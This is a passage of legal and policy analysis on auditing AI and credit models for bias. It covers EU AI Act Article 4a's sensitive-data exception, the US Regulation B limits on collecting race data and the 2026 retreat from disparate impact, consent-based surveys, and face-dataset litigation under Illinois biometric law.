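Paragraph 2 may also cover more sources of bias than paragraph 1. Paragraph 1 refers to Article 10(2), which concerns the data sets that providers use to train, validate and test a system. Van Bekkum concluded from the same reference in Article 10(5) that a provider could not use the exception to look for bias that came from the algorithm's design or from the people using it, as the bias at Breeze may have. Paragraph 2 lists the same harms but does not mention data sets. Read literally, the two paragraphs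 give a dating app more freedom to investigate bias than a vendor of hiring software, which makes little sense because hiring is the high-risk use. The lender that built its own model avoids this problem because it is also a deployer. A court might avoid it by reading paragraph 1 more broadly than van Bekkum read Article 10(5).

Both paragraphs cover all special-category data, including trade-union membership, and freedom of association is a fundamental right. An employer can therefore probably use the exception to check a shift-scheduling model for bias against union members.

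However, the exception covers only AI systems. Van Bekkum reads the Act's definition of an AI system as generally excluding simple software that follows rules written by a programmer, and decisions that people make unaided clearly fall outside it. A lender may therefore be allowed to test its new model for ethnic bias but not the loan officers who made the decisions before, in which case it can't tell whether the model is more or less biased than they were.

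Under its last sentence, paragraph 2 creates no obligation to detect or correct bias. Providers of high-risk systems will have that obligation under Article 10(2), but a deployer can choose not to check for bias, though it may still be liable for indirect discrimination under equality law. Because paragraph 2 creates no obligation, a deployer also can't use it as the legal obligation that would justify processing under the GDPR. A private company will usually have to rely on its legitimate interests instead, and a public authority on its public task.

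### The dispute over the necessity test

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) set a looser test than the legislature adopted.

| | Article 10(5), 2024 | Commission proposal, November 2025 | Article 4a, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may use the exception | Providers of high-risk systems | Providers and deployers of any AI system or model | Providers and deployers of any AI system or model |
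| Test for providers of high-risk systems | Strictly necessary | Necessary | Strictly necessary |
| Test for everyone else | No permission | Necessary and proportionate | Strictly necessary |

The Commission argued that systems outside the high-risk list can also discriminate, and said the change would make it easier to comply with data protection law. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's own institutions, responded in January 2026 with *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), which supported the wider scope in principle. The two bodies reasoned that a bias test creates risks for the people whose data it uses, but a biased system may put many more people at risk once it is on the market. They also accepted that no list of high-risk systems could ever be complete.

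The EDPB and EDPS objected that exceptions to the ban on processing sensitive data should be narrow. They asked the legislature to restore the strict necessity requirement for everyone and, for systems outside the high-risk list, to allow the processing only where the harm from bias would be "sufficiently serious". They also wanted examples of systems that would qualify. The proposal stated that paragraph 1 "may apply" to other providers and deployers, and they thought this left unclear whether those organisations would be required to look for bias or only permitted to.

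Niestadt (2026) reports in *Parliament's emerging position on the Digital Omnibus on AI* that the Council restored the requirement of strict necessity in its negotiating position of 13 March 2026. On 18 March, two committees of the European Parliament adopted a report that reworded the conditions for using sensitive data. The full Parliament settled its position on 26 March, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026). Parliament and the Council reached a provisional agreement on 7 May, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert. Both paragraphs of the final article require strict necessity.

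The legislature did not adopt everything the data protection authorities asked for. The final text requires that a bias be likely to cause one of the listed harms, but not that the harm be serious. The legislature did add an example in recital 9 about tools that score applications for public permits or licences and can wrongly exclude some groups from public services. It also specified that the exception creates no duty.

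The dispute probably mattered more for how much sensitive data an organisation may use than for whether it may use any. The Commission's draft already contained condition (a), so the lender would have had to rule out synthetic and anonymised data under either version. Strict necessity gives a regulator firmer grounds to ask why the lender labelled all 1,000 applicants when 300 would have been enough, or kept the labels for two years instead of six months. If the legislature had dropped "strictly", companies could also have argued that it meant to lower the standard.

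In *The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the digital-rights network EDRi urged legislators to reject the whole reform package. But it criticised proposed changes to the GDPR and the EU's electronic privacy rules, so this is weak evidence of opposition to Article 4a. The data protection authorities supported the wider scope, which suggests that a commitment to privacy does not by itself lead to rejecting the exception.

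### Collecting new data

Article 4a permits organisations to "process" special-category data, and the GDPR's definition of processing includes collection. Van Bekkum also read Article 10(5) as allowing providers to collect new data. The lender can therefore survey its applicants about their ethnic origin. But it can't make them answer, and if one group is less willing to reply, the results may be misleading.

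Purpose limitation still applies to reusing old data, such as the places of birth on passport copies. Place of birth alone would also not be enough, since the CJEU held in *Jyske Finans* (2017) that a single criterion cannot determine someone's ethnic origin. Van Bekkum found no established practice on whether an audit should use people's own descriptions of their ethnicity or a fixed set of criteria.

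Estimating ethnic origin from surnames also counts as processing, so Article 4a could cover it. The lender would have to explain why estimates were strictly necessary when it could have asked applicants for their ethnicity. It might argue that too few would reply, but it would then be assigning an ethnicity to people who had chosen not to disclose theirs.

### Monitoring a system over time

A model that treats groups alike at launch may stop doing so when the applicants change or when its own decisions become training data for the next version. If the lender refuses most applicants from one neighbourhood, it never learns which of the refused applicants would have repaid, and a model trained on its records may keep refusing people from that neighbourhood. Article 4a(2) refers specifically to these feedback loops, in which a system's outputs influence its later inputs. Yet condition (e) requires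 the lender to delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias.

Van Bekkum argued that the legislature left monitoring out of Article 10(5) to prevent providers from processing sensitive data throughout a system's life. Deployers can now test systems in use, which weakens that argument, but the deletion rule still makes it hard to keep a permanent file of applicants' ethnic origins.

The lender can instead run a series of separate audits. It could survey 300 applicants this year, find the gap, retrain the model and check the new version against the same labels. It should be able to keep the labels until this check is finished, because the bias is arguably not corrected until the lender has confirmed that the retraining worked. It would then delete the labels, keep the anonymous approval rates for comparison and survey a new sample next year.

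Some tests need the labels for longer. To check whether its model overestimates the risk of lending to group B, the lender must see how many borrowers from each group repay, which may take three years. It could set a three-year retention period. But if it closes the gap in approval rates after six months, a regulator might say that the lender has corrected the bias and must delete the labels. The lender could reply that errors in predicting repayment are a separate bias that it has not yet corrected. This reply would be stronger if the lender had recorded both aims at the start. The lender could also turn the labelled records into anonymised or synthetic data before deleting them, though this data would describe past applicants and become less useful as the population changed.

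### General-purpose language models

Article 10(5) covered only high-risk systems, so the developer of a general-purpose language model could not have relied on it for the model itself. Article 4a(2) covers "other AI systems and models", which includes a general-purpose model even before anyone builds a product on it.

The developer may still find the conditions hard to meet. Strict necessity requires a precise purpose, but the developer often does not know whether a customer will use the model to write advertisements, answer medical questions or screen job applicants. Condition (a) also bars the developer from using real people's sensitive data for a test that can be done effectively with invented data, and invented data, such as paired CVs, work well for many tests of language models.

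The case for real data is stronger when the bias depends on how people write or speak. A chatbot might give worse medical advice to people who write in a dialect common among one ethnic group, and invented prompts could imitate that dialect badly. The developer could then rely on Article 4a to compare the answers that people from different groups receive.

The exception, in Article 4a, allows developers to process sensitive data only as far as strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Text gathered from the web contains a great deal of information about people's health, religion and politics, and a developer who trains on it to make a model more capable needs a separate legal justification.

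The position changes when a company adapts the model for a particular use. Van Bekkum gives the example of a small insurer that fine-tunes a large AI firm's model on its own data, and finds it unclear whether this makes the insurer a provider. Under Article 10(5), the insurer could have used the exception only if it was a provider. Under Article 4a, it can use the exception either way, but whether it has a duty to look for bias still depends on whether it is a provider. An employer that turns a general chatbot into a tool for ranking job applicants may also become the provider of a high-risk system, because it has changed the system's purpose. If so, from December 2027 it would have to look for bias in any data it used to train or test the tool.

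## American rules against asking about race and against using the answer

American law has no general ban on processing data about race or religion, but lenders may not ask most applicants about these traits or let the answers affect a loan. Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) in 1974 to stop discrimination by sex and marital status, and added race, colour, religion, national origin and age in 1976. The Federal Reserve Board wrote the detailed rules, called Regulation B, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator of consumer finance, took over most of the rule-writing in 2011.

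### The ban on asking

Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information*, a lender may not ask about the race, colour, religion, national origin or sex of an applicant, or of anyone else in connection with the loan. Age is not on that list. According to the FDIC's manual for bank examiners, *V-7 Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)* (2024), a statistically sound scoring system may even use age to predict repayment, as long as it does not count old age against an applicant. A credit-card company can therefore use the dates of birth in its files to compare approval rates by age, but it has no data for the same comparison by race.

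In *Equal Credit Opportunity* (2003), the Federal Reserve Board reasoned that banning lenders from asking about race makes them less likely to take it into account unlawfully. This makes sense for a loan officer who decides on paper applications and might be prejudiced, but less so for a statistical model, which can pick up much of the same information from postcodes and surnames.

The Board twice tried to lift the ban for loans other than mortgages. It made its first proposal in 1995, and most commenters opposed it. The Board withdrew it the next year, saying that such a politically sensitive matter was better left to Congress. The Justice Department and some bank regulators remained worried about discrimination in small-business lending, though their evidence was anecdotal. In August 1999 the Board proposed letting lenders collect the data voluntarily, and more than 600 commenters responded.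 Most federal financial regulators supported the proposal, as did the Justice Department, consumer groups and a few banks.

Most of the industry wanted to keep the ban. Lenders feared that they would be pressured to collect the data, and that people would then sue them using unreliable figures. Some thought customers would find the question offensive and go elsewhere, or that a voluntary scheme would soon become compulsory. Several said they would not collect the data even if the Board let them.

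In 2003 the Board kept the ban. It thought unrestricted collection would create some risk of discrimination, for example if lenders asked only certain applicants, and it doubted that data gathered without common standards would be reliable. These are better arguments against the 1999 proposal than against collecting the data at all, since the Board could have required lenders to ask everyone the same question. Some members of Congress had argued that ECOA itself requires the ban. The Board disagreed, and if it was right, the CFPB could lift the ban without new legislation.

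### Why mortgage lenders have the data

The rule for mortgages is the opposite. Since 1977 Regulation B has required lenders to record the race or national origin, sex, marital status and age of people who apply for loans to buy a home or refinance one. In 1989 Congress added a similar duty to the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act, which also covers home-improvement loans. The Federal Reserve Board attributed the difference to specific concerns about discrimination in home lending in the 1970s and to enforcement agencies' need for data to monitor it.

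As a result, researchers know far more about racial disparities in mortgages than in other credit. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) press release, cites a report by New York's attorney general that lenders refuse mortgages to applicants of colour more often than to white applicants, regardless of credit score, income and loan size. Researchers cannot routinely make that comparison for credit cards or car loans, because lenders' files do not record applicants' race.

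The contrast also weakens the case for the ban. Mortgage lenders have held data on applicants' race for almost fifty years, under rules that forbid using it in loan decisions. If holding the data led lenders to discriminate, the effect would be likely to appear in mortgage lending. But mortgages also get more scrutiny than other loans because the data exist, so a lender that held the data without that scrutiny might behave worse.

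### The self-test exception

When the Board kept the ban in 2003, it made an exception for self-tests. Congress had created a privilege for self-tests in 1996 to encourage lenders to look for and correct their own violations. A self-test is a programme, practice or study that a lender designs and uses specifically to check its compliance with ECOA. It must produce information that the lender could not get from its loan files.

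Suppose the lender with 1,000 applicants makes car loans. It should first write a plan that sets out the purpose and method of the test, the loans and area it covers, who will analyse the data, and when. It may then ask applicants for their race, but it has to tell them that:

- they do not have to answer;
- it is asking in order to monitor its compliance with ECOA;
- federal law forbids it to discriminate on the basis of the answer, or of a refusal to answer;
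- its staff will record certain details from appearance or surname if the applicant does not give them, where that is the case.

The lender must keep the answers separate from its loan files, and only the people running the test may use them. If the test shows that a violation more likely than not occurred, the lender must take appropriate corrective action to keep the privilege.

In return, government agencies cannot obtain the results in an examination or investigation, and neither they nor applicants can obtain them in a case brought under ECOA. But the privilege does not cover the results when a mortgage lender analyses race data already in its application files, because the analysis creates no new data. And because the privilege applies to claims under ECOA, someone suing under a state law may be free to demand the same results. A lender that uses the data for marketing loses the privilege,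 unless the marketing is part of the corrective action.

Few lenders seem to use the exception, although confidential tests leave little public trace. Five years after the Board created the exception, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, titled a report *Race and Gender Data Are Limited for Nonmortgage Lending* (2008). The incentives help explain this, because a self-test may reveal a violation that the lender then has to correct, possibly at great expense, and a lender that skips the test has no awkward result to protect.

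### Four things a lender can do about a gap

Even if the lender obtains the labels lawfully, Regulation B bars it from considering race, colour, religion, national origin or sex in any aspect of a credit transaction, unless the law provides otherwise. Considering them is disparate treatment. Until July 2026, Regulation B also recognised disparate impact, which it called the "effects test". Under that test, a lender could justify an unequal result only by a legitimate business need that it could not reasonably meet as well with a smaller disparity.

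A lender that found a gap could therefore face legal claims whether or not it tried to close it. Rejected applicants from group B might claim disparate impact if the lender left the gap alone, and applicants from group A who lost out might claim disparate treatment if it used the labels to close the gap. The seriousness of the disparate treatment risk depends on what the lender does. In the following invented example, the lender starts with the model from the earlier audit and considers three responses.

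| | Approved from group A | Approved from group B | Ratio of approval rates | Expected defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 480 (60%) | 80 (40%) | 0.67 | 28 |
| Choose another model | 464 (58%) | 96 (48%) | 0.83 | 28 |
| Train with a fairness constraint | 456 (57%) | 104 (52%) | 0.91 | 31 |
| Lower the pass mark for group B | 480 (60%) | 120 (60%) | 1.00 | 34 |

**Measuring the gap** is the safest act. It changes nobody's loan, and the self-test exception exists for this purpose.

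The next use of the race labels is **choosing the less discriminatory of two models**. The lender's developers train several models without race and find two that predict repayment equally well. They use the labels only to see which of the two has the smaller gap. Every applicant then faces the same model and pass mark, so two people with identical applications get the same answer. Still, 16 fewer people from group A get a loan, and those who lose out could point out that the lender picked the model partly because of its racial results.

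**Training with a fairness constraint** builds the comparison into the model. Ordinary training looks for the settings that make the prediction error as small as possible. With a constraint, the computer might minimise

prediction error + λ × (difference between the groups' approval rates),

where λ is a number the developer chooses. At zero, the gap has no influence. The higher the number, the more accuracy the developer is willing to give up for a smaller gap. The finished model does not need anyone's race, but race has helped to set every weight in it.

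In *Does Mitigating ML's Impact Disparity Require Treatment Disparity?* (2018), Lipton, McAuley and Chouldechova showed that a model trained this way may reward irrelevant traits that correlate with group membership. In their hiring example, hair length stood in for sex. The lender's model might similarly add points for living in the South postcode, where most of group B lives. That would help the 100 people from group A who live there but not the 50 from group B who live in the North.

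Setting a different pass mark for each racial group is the clearest violation, because two applicants with the same score can get different decisions based on their race. In 1991, Congress expressly banned employers from the equivalent practice of using different cut-off scores by race or sex on employment tests.

### What *Ricci* and the Harvard ruling add

In *Ricci v. DeStefano*, an employment case, the Supreme Court found disparate treatment when New Haven discarded its promotion exam after firefighters had studied for it and taken it. The Court added that, before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. For a lender, withdrawing approvals it has already given resembles what New Haven did, while replacing its model for future applicants looks more like designing a test.

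In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court ruled against admissions systems that took applicants' race into account. One of its objections was that places were limited, so favoring some applicants disadvantaged others. The ruling applied the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, which binds public bodies, and a statute that extends the same standard to institutions with federal funding. It shows how strictly the Court limits the use of race in deciding between individuals, though it does not directly govern a private lender's credit model.

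Some commenters on the CFPB's later proposals argued that credit differs from admissions because borrowers do not compete for a fixed number of places. In the example, whether they compete depends on the method. If the lender makes 560 loans whichever model it uses, each extra approval in group B means one fewer in group A. If the lender instead sets a lower pass mark for group B, nobody in group A loses a loan, but the law forbids this method most clearly.

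Scholars disagree about how the law should treat the use of race in building a model. Ho and Xiang, in *Affirmative Algorithms* (2020), warned even before the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling on Harvard's admissions that courts would probably treat many fairness techniques as affirmative action, and that the law on university admissions was especially hostile to giving race a fixed numerical weight. They found more support in cases on government contracts, which had allowed numerical remedies for an institution's own past discrimination. Pauline Kim, in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022), argues instead that one should first ask whether a particular use of race in building a model discriminates against anyone. Only if it does would the developer need the special justification that affirmative action requires.

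Kim's approach fits the choice between two equally good models well, because nobody in group A had a right to the first model and the lender might have chosen the second for some other reason. The approach is harder to apply to a constraint that reduces accuracy, because some applicants then lose loans they would have received under the best available prediction. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel would object even to the choice between models if the lender's purpose was to alter the racial balance. Until the courts decide a case about a retrained model, a cautious lender will look for a way to justify the second model without mentioning race, such as by showing that it drops an input that adds little to the predictions.

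### The federal retreat from disparate impact

In April 2025 President Trump issued Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to stop using disparate-impact liability wherever the law allows. An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so agencies had to carry out the policy through their own rules and enforcement. The law firm Cooley notes in *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* that one federal bank regulator removed disparate impact from its guidance and postponed its fair-lending examinations.

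The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a rule published on 22 April and in effect since 21 July, made the largest change for lenders. Regulation B now states that the effects test does not apply under ECOA. Neutral criteria remain unlawful only where they work as proxies "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" because of a protected characteristic. The CFPB received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted its proposal without substantive changes.

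The word "advantaging" matters for model correction. If a developer adds a constraint to raise group B's approval rate, and the constrained model gives points for living in the South, an applicant from the North could argue that the postcode has become an intentional proxy for race. The developer could reply that nobody chose the postcode for that purpose and that the pattern emerged in training, but having chosen the goal weakens this defence. Choosing between two existing models is easier to defend, as long as neither relies on a variable that someone included because of race.

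### The argument over ECOA's wording

The CFPB bases the change on the text of ECOA. The Supreme Court first accepted disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), a case about job requirements that excluded many black workers without measuring the ability to do the work. It later accepted such claims under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act and the Fair Housing Act, emphasising phrases about the results of an action, such as "otherwise adversely affect" in the first and "otherwise make unavailable" in the second. ECOA contains no such phrase. It forbids lenders to discriminate against an applicant "on the basis of" race and the other listed traits, and the CFPB concludes that these words do not refer to effects.

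Regulation B stated the opposite for almost fifty years. The CFPB says this was because the Federal Reserve Board relied only on legislative history, meaning the reports that congressional committees wrote about the bill, and never analysed the text. It also thinks that the threat of liability for unequal results pushes lenders to balance their decisions by race, and that a narrower reading of ECOA avoids this constitutional problem.

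NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* gives the opposing view. The Supreme Court itself used the phrase "on the basis of" in *Griggs*, and Congress wrote ECOA soon afterwards with that decision in mind. In 1976 a Senate committee reported that courts were free to look at the effects of a lender's practices, and cited *Griggs* as a guide. Other critics pointed to ECOA's provision on punitive damages, which requires courts to consider how far a violation was intentional. That requirement would make little sense if every violation had to be intentional. The CFPB replies that violations can be intentional to different degrees.

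Some supporters of the rule discount the 1976 reports because Congress had passed the key wording two years earlier. That objection is weak for race, because Congress added race to the list in 1976, when it re-enacted the whole of ECOA.

The critics' best precedent is *Inclusive Communities* (2015), in which the Supreme Court considered two housing provisions. The second forbids businesses to "discriminate against any person" in property loans and similar transactions because of race. Like ECOA, it does not mention effects, but the Court held that it covers disparate impact. The CFPB points out that an exemption for property appraisers in the same section would be meaningless without such liability, and that ECOA has no comparable exemption. The difference is real, but the Court also relied on an earlier decision about similar wording in an education law.

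Lower courts have not settled whether ECOA allows disparate-impact claims. One federal appeals court accepted them in 1982, and another did so in 1987 in a decision that the Supreme Court vacated on other grounds. Two more have assumed, without deciding, that such claims exist. The CFPB is right that none of these courts analysed the text closely. But since the Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision, judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of a statute, so a rejected applicant can still bring a disparate-impact claim and ask the court to disagree with the bureau.

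Opponents have also challenged the rule itself. The National Fair Housing Alliance sued in Washington in May 2026, arguing that the rule conflicts with ECOA and that the CFPB adopted it through an inadequate process, but did not ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime. The National Urban League and a group of Massachusetts development organisations filed a second suit in Boston on 29 October, with NCLC among their lawyers. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* described a widening legal battle that day. Neither court appears to have ruled on the rule's validity since.

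### What lenders may ask now

The April rule did not amend the ban on asking. NCLC lists the provisions on what lenders can request among the unchanged parts of Regulation B. However, one exception to the ban has become narrower. Lenders may ask about a protected characteristic to find out whether someone qualifies for a special purpose credit programme, which offers loans to people who could not otherwise get them. For-profit lenders can no longer base such a programme on race, colour, national origin or sex, so they have no reason to ask about those traits for this purpose.

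Several lenders and trade groups wanted the CFPB to confirm that they may still check their compliance by estimating applicants' race statistically. The bureau did not forbid the practice, but it declined to confirm that it is allowed, saying the necessary guidance would be too detailed for a regulation. In explaining its constitutional concerns, it also said that the threat of liability compels lenders to do fair-lending analyses, and that statement is unlikely to encourage lenders to do them.

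The CFPB has also cut back the data that lenders must collect from small businesses. Section 1071 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires lenders to find out whether an applicant is a women-owned or minority-owned business. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, a rule of 1 May 2026 exempts merchant cash advances, agricultural loans and small transactions. The rule also drops the detailed subcategories of race and ethnicity and no longer requires lenders to report prices or the reasons for refusals. The compliance date is 1 January 2028. The accounting firm KPMG (2026) thinks the rule makes little difference to lenders' present duties, because litigation and delays had already held up the previous version.

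When the data arrive, auditors will be able to compare how often covered lenders refuse minority-owned and other businesses, but because of the cuts they won't be able to tell whether lenders charge the two groups different interest rates. Without the reasons for refusal, it will be harder to tell whether weaker finances explain a gap in refusal rates. A single category for Asian owners could also hide a low approval rate for Vietnamese-American businesses behind a high one for Indian-American businesses.

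### Where disparate impact still counts

Mortgage lenders remain liable for disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act. The Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed in January 2026 to repeal its disparate-impact regulation, but the Supreme Court based this liability on the statute, which an agency cannot repeal.

State law is the main remaining source of liability for credit cards, car loans and personal loans. According to NCLC, every state except Mississippi has a credit-discrimination statute, though not all of them cover disparate impact. NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York as having strong laws. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that credit decisions with a disparate impact may break the state's fair-lending law. Maryland strengthened its protection in May 2026, but only for housing.

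A law that makes lenders liable for unequal results does not necessarily require them to test for such results, but in practice it can come close to requiring it. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest Operations, which she accused of failing to test its models for disparate impact, among other things.

State officials may also be able to solve the data problem. Regulation B lets a lender collect otherwise forbidden information when a state regulation, or an order or agreement involving a state enforcement agency, requires it for monitoring compliance with state law. A state that wanted car lenders to test their models by race could therefore require them to ask applicants their race, without waiting for the CFPB to lift the ban.

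### Auditing without the data or the liability

Under the old rules, a car lender could not routinely ask about race but could be held responsible if its model disadvantaged a racial group. This gave it a reason to measure the effect, through a self-test or estimates. The April rule removes much of that reason but keeps the restriction on asking.

The CFPB expects lenders to do less auditing. It counts as savings the time and money they now spend on "creating, testing, validating, and auditing models" for disparate-impact risks. It also argues that the harm to consumers may be very limited because other laws still discourage practices with a disparate impact. One consumer group called these two claims inconsistent. They are in tension for any single loan, because a lender that keeps testing due to other laws saves little, and its applicants lose the protection if it stops.

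Both claims can be true of different loans. Mortgage lenders have the data and are still liable, so they have good reason to keep testing. A national card issuer that uses one model everywhere may also keep testing, because it lends in New York and Massachusetts. Testing will probably drop most at lenders that make car or personal loans only in states with weak laws. They have no race data and, if the CFPB is right about ECOA, little liability for what the data would reveal. The CFPB agrees that the rule may affect smaller lenders more, which have fewer resources for managing legal risk.

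Even lenders that want to audit may find it harder to use the self-test exception, which covers tests of compliance with ECOA. If ECOA prohibits only intentional discrimination, a study of whether a neutral model has unequal results may no longer qualify, and the lender then could not ask applicants their race for it. The lender could describe the study as a search for disparate treatment. That is convincing where loan officers can override the model or negotiate interest rates, but less so where a model that does not use race as an input makes every decision, because the only intentional discrimination left to find is a proxy that someone included on purpose.

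If the study does qualify, the new rule could let the lender find the gap between 60% and 40%, leave the model alone and still keep the results from regulators and from applicants who sue under ECOA. The lender has to correct only a likely violation, and on the CFPB's reading the gap is not a violation if a neutral postcode variable causes it.

The change also weakens a defence for lenders that want to close the gap. Under *Ricci*, strong evidence of disparate-impact liability could have excused New Haven, and a car lender could once have made a similar argument under ECOA. If ECOA has no such liability, the lender must rely on state law, and it is unclear whether the risk of state liability can justify conduct that a federal statute treats as discrimination.

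Supporters of the rule and the CFPB answer that lenders want to make every profitable loan, so they will look for unnecessary obstacles to lending even without legal pressure. This is partly right, because a model that wrongly refuses good borrowers costs the lender money. But a lender does not see whether the people it refused would have repaid, and it has no commercial reason to drop a variable that slightly raises its profits, even if that variable greatly widens the racial gap.

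The CFPB also stresses that intentional discrimination remains illegal, including the deliberate use of proxies. Evidence of it often starts with a difference in results between groups. Some lenders asked the CFPB to declare that statistical imbalances alone are not enough to prove disparate treatment, but the bureau left that to the courts. A rejected applicant for a car loan may therefore still use statistics to support such a claim, but must first get them from a lender that in most cases was not allowed to ask about race.

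## Consent, volunteers and face images

The obvious way to obtain a missing attribute is to ask people for it. But an audit that relies on consent can fail because the consent is invalid or because the people who give it differ from those who don't. Fixing one of these problems often makes the other worse.

### Freedom to refuse and to withdraw

Job applicants and employees often don't feel free to refuse, which can make their consent invalid under the GDPR. Benefit claimants have even less freedom to refuse, because they may need the agency's money for rent and cannot apply elsewhere. According to the GDPR's preamble, consent given to a public authority is unlikely to be free. A promise that their answers won't affect the claim helps only if claimants believe it. A benefits agency that wants to audit its AI system will usually do better to rely on a law that permits the audit, such as Article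 4a of the AI Act.

People can withdraw their consent at any time, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. Approval rates that an organisation has already calculated from a person's answer remain lawful, but the organisation generally has to delete the answer. It then has a smaller, and perhaps less representative, sample for testing the next version of its model.

### Who answers the survey

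Suppose the lender with 1,000 applicants tells each applicant its decision and then asks which group they belong to. In group A, half of the approved applicants and half of the rejected ones answer. In group B, 60% of approved applicants answer but only 30% of rejected applicants do, perhaps because they distrust the lender.

| | Approved | Rejected | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, all applicants | 480 | 320 | 60% |
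| Group A, those who answer | 240 | 160 | 60% |
| Group B, all applicants | 80 | 120 | 40% |
| Group B, those who answer | 48 | 36 | 57% |

The true ratio of approval rates is 0.67, but the survey gives 0.95, well above the four-fifths threshold. The survey received 484 responses, and surveying ten times as many applicants would give the same wrong ratio if they behaved the same way.

The size of the error depends on how much more willing approved applicants are to answer:

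odds of approval in the survey = true odds × (response rate of approved applicants ÷ response rate of rejected applicants).

In group B, the true odds of approval are 2 to 3. Approved applicants are twice as likely to answer, so the odds in the survey become 4 to 3, an approval rate of 57%. If rejected applicants were instead twice as likely to answer, perhaps out of anger, the odds would be 1 to 3. The survey would then show an approval rate of 25% and a ratio of 0.42, which exaggerates the gap.

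The usual statistical correction doesn't help much here. The lender knows its decision on every applicant, so it can see that 51% of approved applicants answered and 45% of rejected ones did. It could give rejected respondents more weight to compensate, but the ratio would still be 0.95, because the correction gives the same extra weight to rejected applicants from both groups when only those from group B are under-represented. To correct the error properly, the lender would need response rates by group, which it can't calculate without the missing labels.

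Following up a random sample of the 516 people who did not answer could reveal more. Of these, 116 belong to group B, and the lender approved only 28% of them, about half the rate among those who answered. A sample of 100 would include about 22 people from group B, enough to suggest that something was wrong if most of them replied.

Asking everyone before the decision would prevent the outcome from influencing who answers, but applicants feel least free to refuse at that point. Their consent is more credible if they are asked afterwards, though the sample is then less reliable. A British lender can ask beforehand more safely because it does not have to rely on consent, but applicants may still leave the question blank.

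### Photographs taken without asking

Some AI systems can be tested on people who are not applying to the organisation for anything. Face recognition software is the clearest case, since a developer can run it on anyone's photograph. Volunteers lose nothing by refusing, and no loan or job decision affects who takes part. For years, however, researchers mostly collected photographs from the web without asking the people in them.

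Collecting face data is risky in Illinois. Under the state's 2008 *Biometric Information Privacy Act*, before a company collects a biometric identifier, such as a scan of someone's face geometry, it must tell the person in writing that it is doing so, why, and how long it will keep the data. It must also obtain a written release, which since August 2024 can be signed electronically. The act does not apply to state and local government agencies, and it has no exception for companies that study bias.

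People can sue under Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act without waiting for a regulator, and the Illinois Supreme Court held in *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019) that they need not show any harm beyond the violation itself. According to Reed Smith's *The Clay decision*, they can recover $1,000 each for a negligent violation and up to $5,000 for an intentional one. Until Illinois amended the act in 2024, companies faced a separate claim for every scan. The amendment limited damages to one recovery per person, and in April 2026 a federal appeals court applied that limit to cases that were already pending. Even with the limit, a dataset with the faces of 10,000 people in Illinois could expose a company to $10 million in damages for negligence alone.

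The act's best-known conflict with bias research involves Diversity in Faces, a dataset that IBM released in 2019. IBM took nearly a million public photographs from Flickr, added measurements of people's facial features, and offered the result to researchers who wanted to make face recognition less biased. Many of the photographs had Creative Commons licences, which permit reuse, but such a licence covers the photographer's copyright, not the privacy of the person pictured. Many dataset developers miss this distinction, according to Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025) in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*.

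In 2020 Illinois residents sued IBM and four companies that they said had obtained the dataset. IBM argued that the act excludes photographs. The judge was not persuaded and let most of the claims proceed, as Biometric Update's *Six of eight claims in IBM biometric data privacy suit upheld* reported. The cases then ended in different ways:

| Defendant | How the case ended |
|---|---|
| IBM and FaceFirst | Dismissed by agreement between the parties |
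| Microsoft and Amazon | Judgment for the companies in October 2022 |
| Google | Settlement in October 2025, on undisclosed terms |

Microsoft and Amazon downloaded the dataset to see whether it would make their products work better for a wider range of people, then decided not to use it, according to Willkie's *Federal judge in Washington dismisses two BIPA-related class action cases* (2022). They won partly because the relevant events had not taken place mainly in Illinois. The claim that they had profited unfairly from the data also failed, because their employees had not used the facial annotations or trained any products on the dataset, as Inside Privacy's *What the Diversity in Faces Litigation Means for Biometric Technologies* explains. Google also won at first because of where the events took place. But after the plaintiffs amended their complaint, Google got only part of it dismissed,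 and the parties settled, according to Biometric Update's *Google settles biometric data privacy lawsuit over attempts to weed out bias*.

None of these outcomes settled whether a company may measure people's faces without consent in order to study bias. The companies' defence against the claim of unfair profit worked because they had not used the dataset. A company that had used it to correct a biased product would have found that claim harder to defend against. Still, the plaintiffs had a real grievance, since people who share holiday pictures do not expect a company to measure their faces and pass on the results.

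### A benchmark built on consent

Sony's research arm, Sony AI, tried to show that researchers can get such data with permission. Its Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), which Xiang and colleagues described in *Nature* in November 2025, contains 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. About 45% of the dataset comes from Africa and 4% from Europe.

Sony hired commercial vendors, which recruited crowd workers online. Participants had to be adults, pass a short English test and sign a consent form, and the vendors had to warn them of risks such as deepfakes. Sony told the vendors not to reward people for recruiting others, so that nobody would feel pushed into signing. Participants sent in up to ten photographs and gave details about themselves, such as their age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone. Vendors had to pay at least the local minimum wage, and the median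 payment to people in the photographs was 12 times that. Generous pay can pressure people with low incomes to take part, but participants could withdraw later and keep the money.

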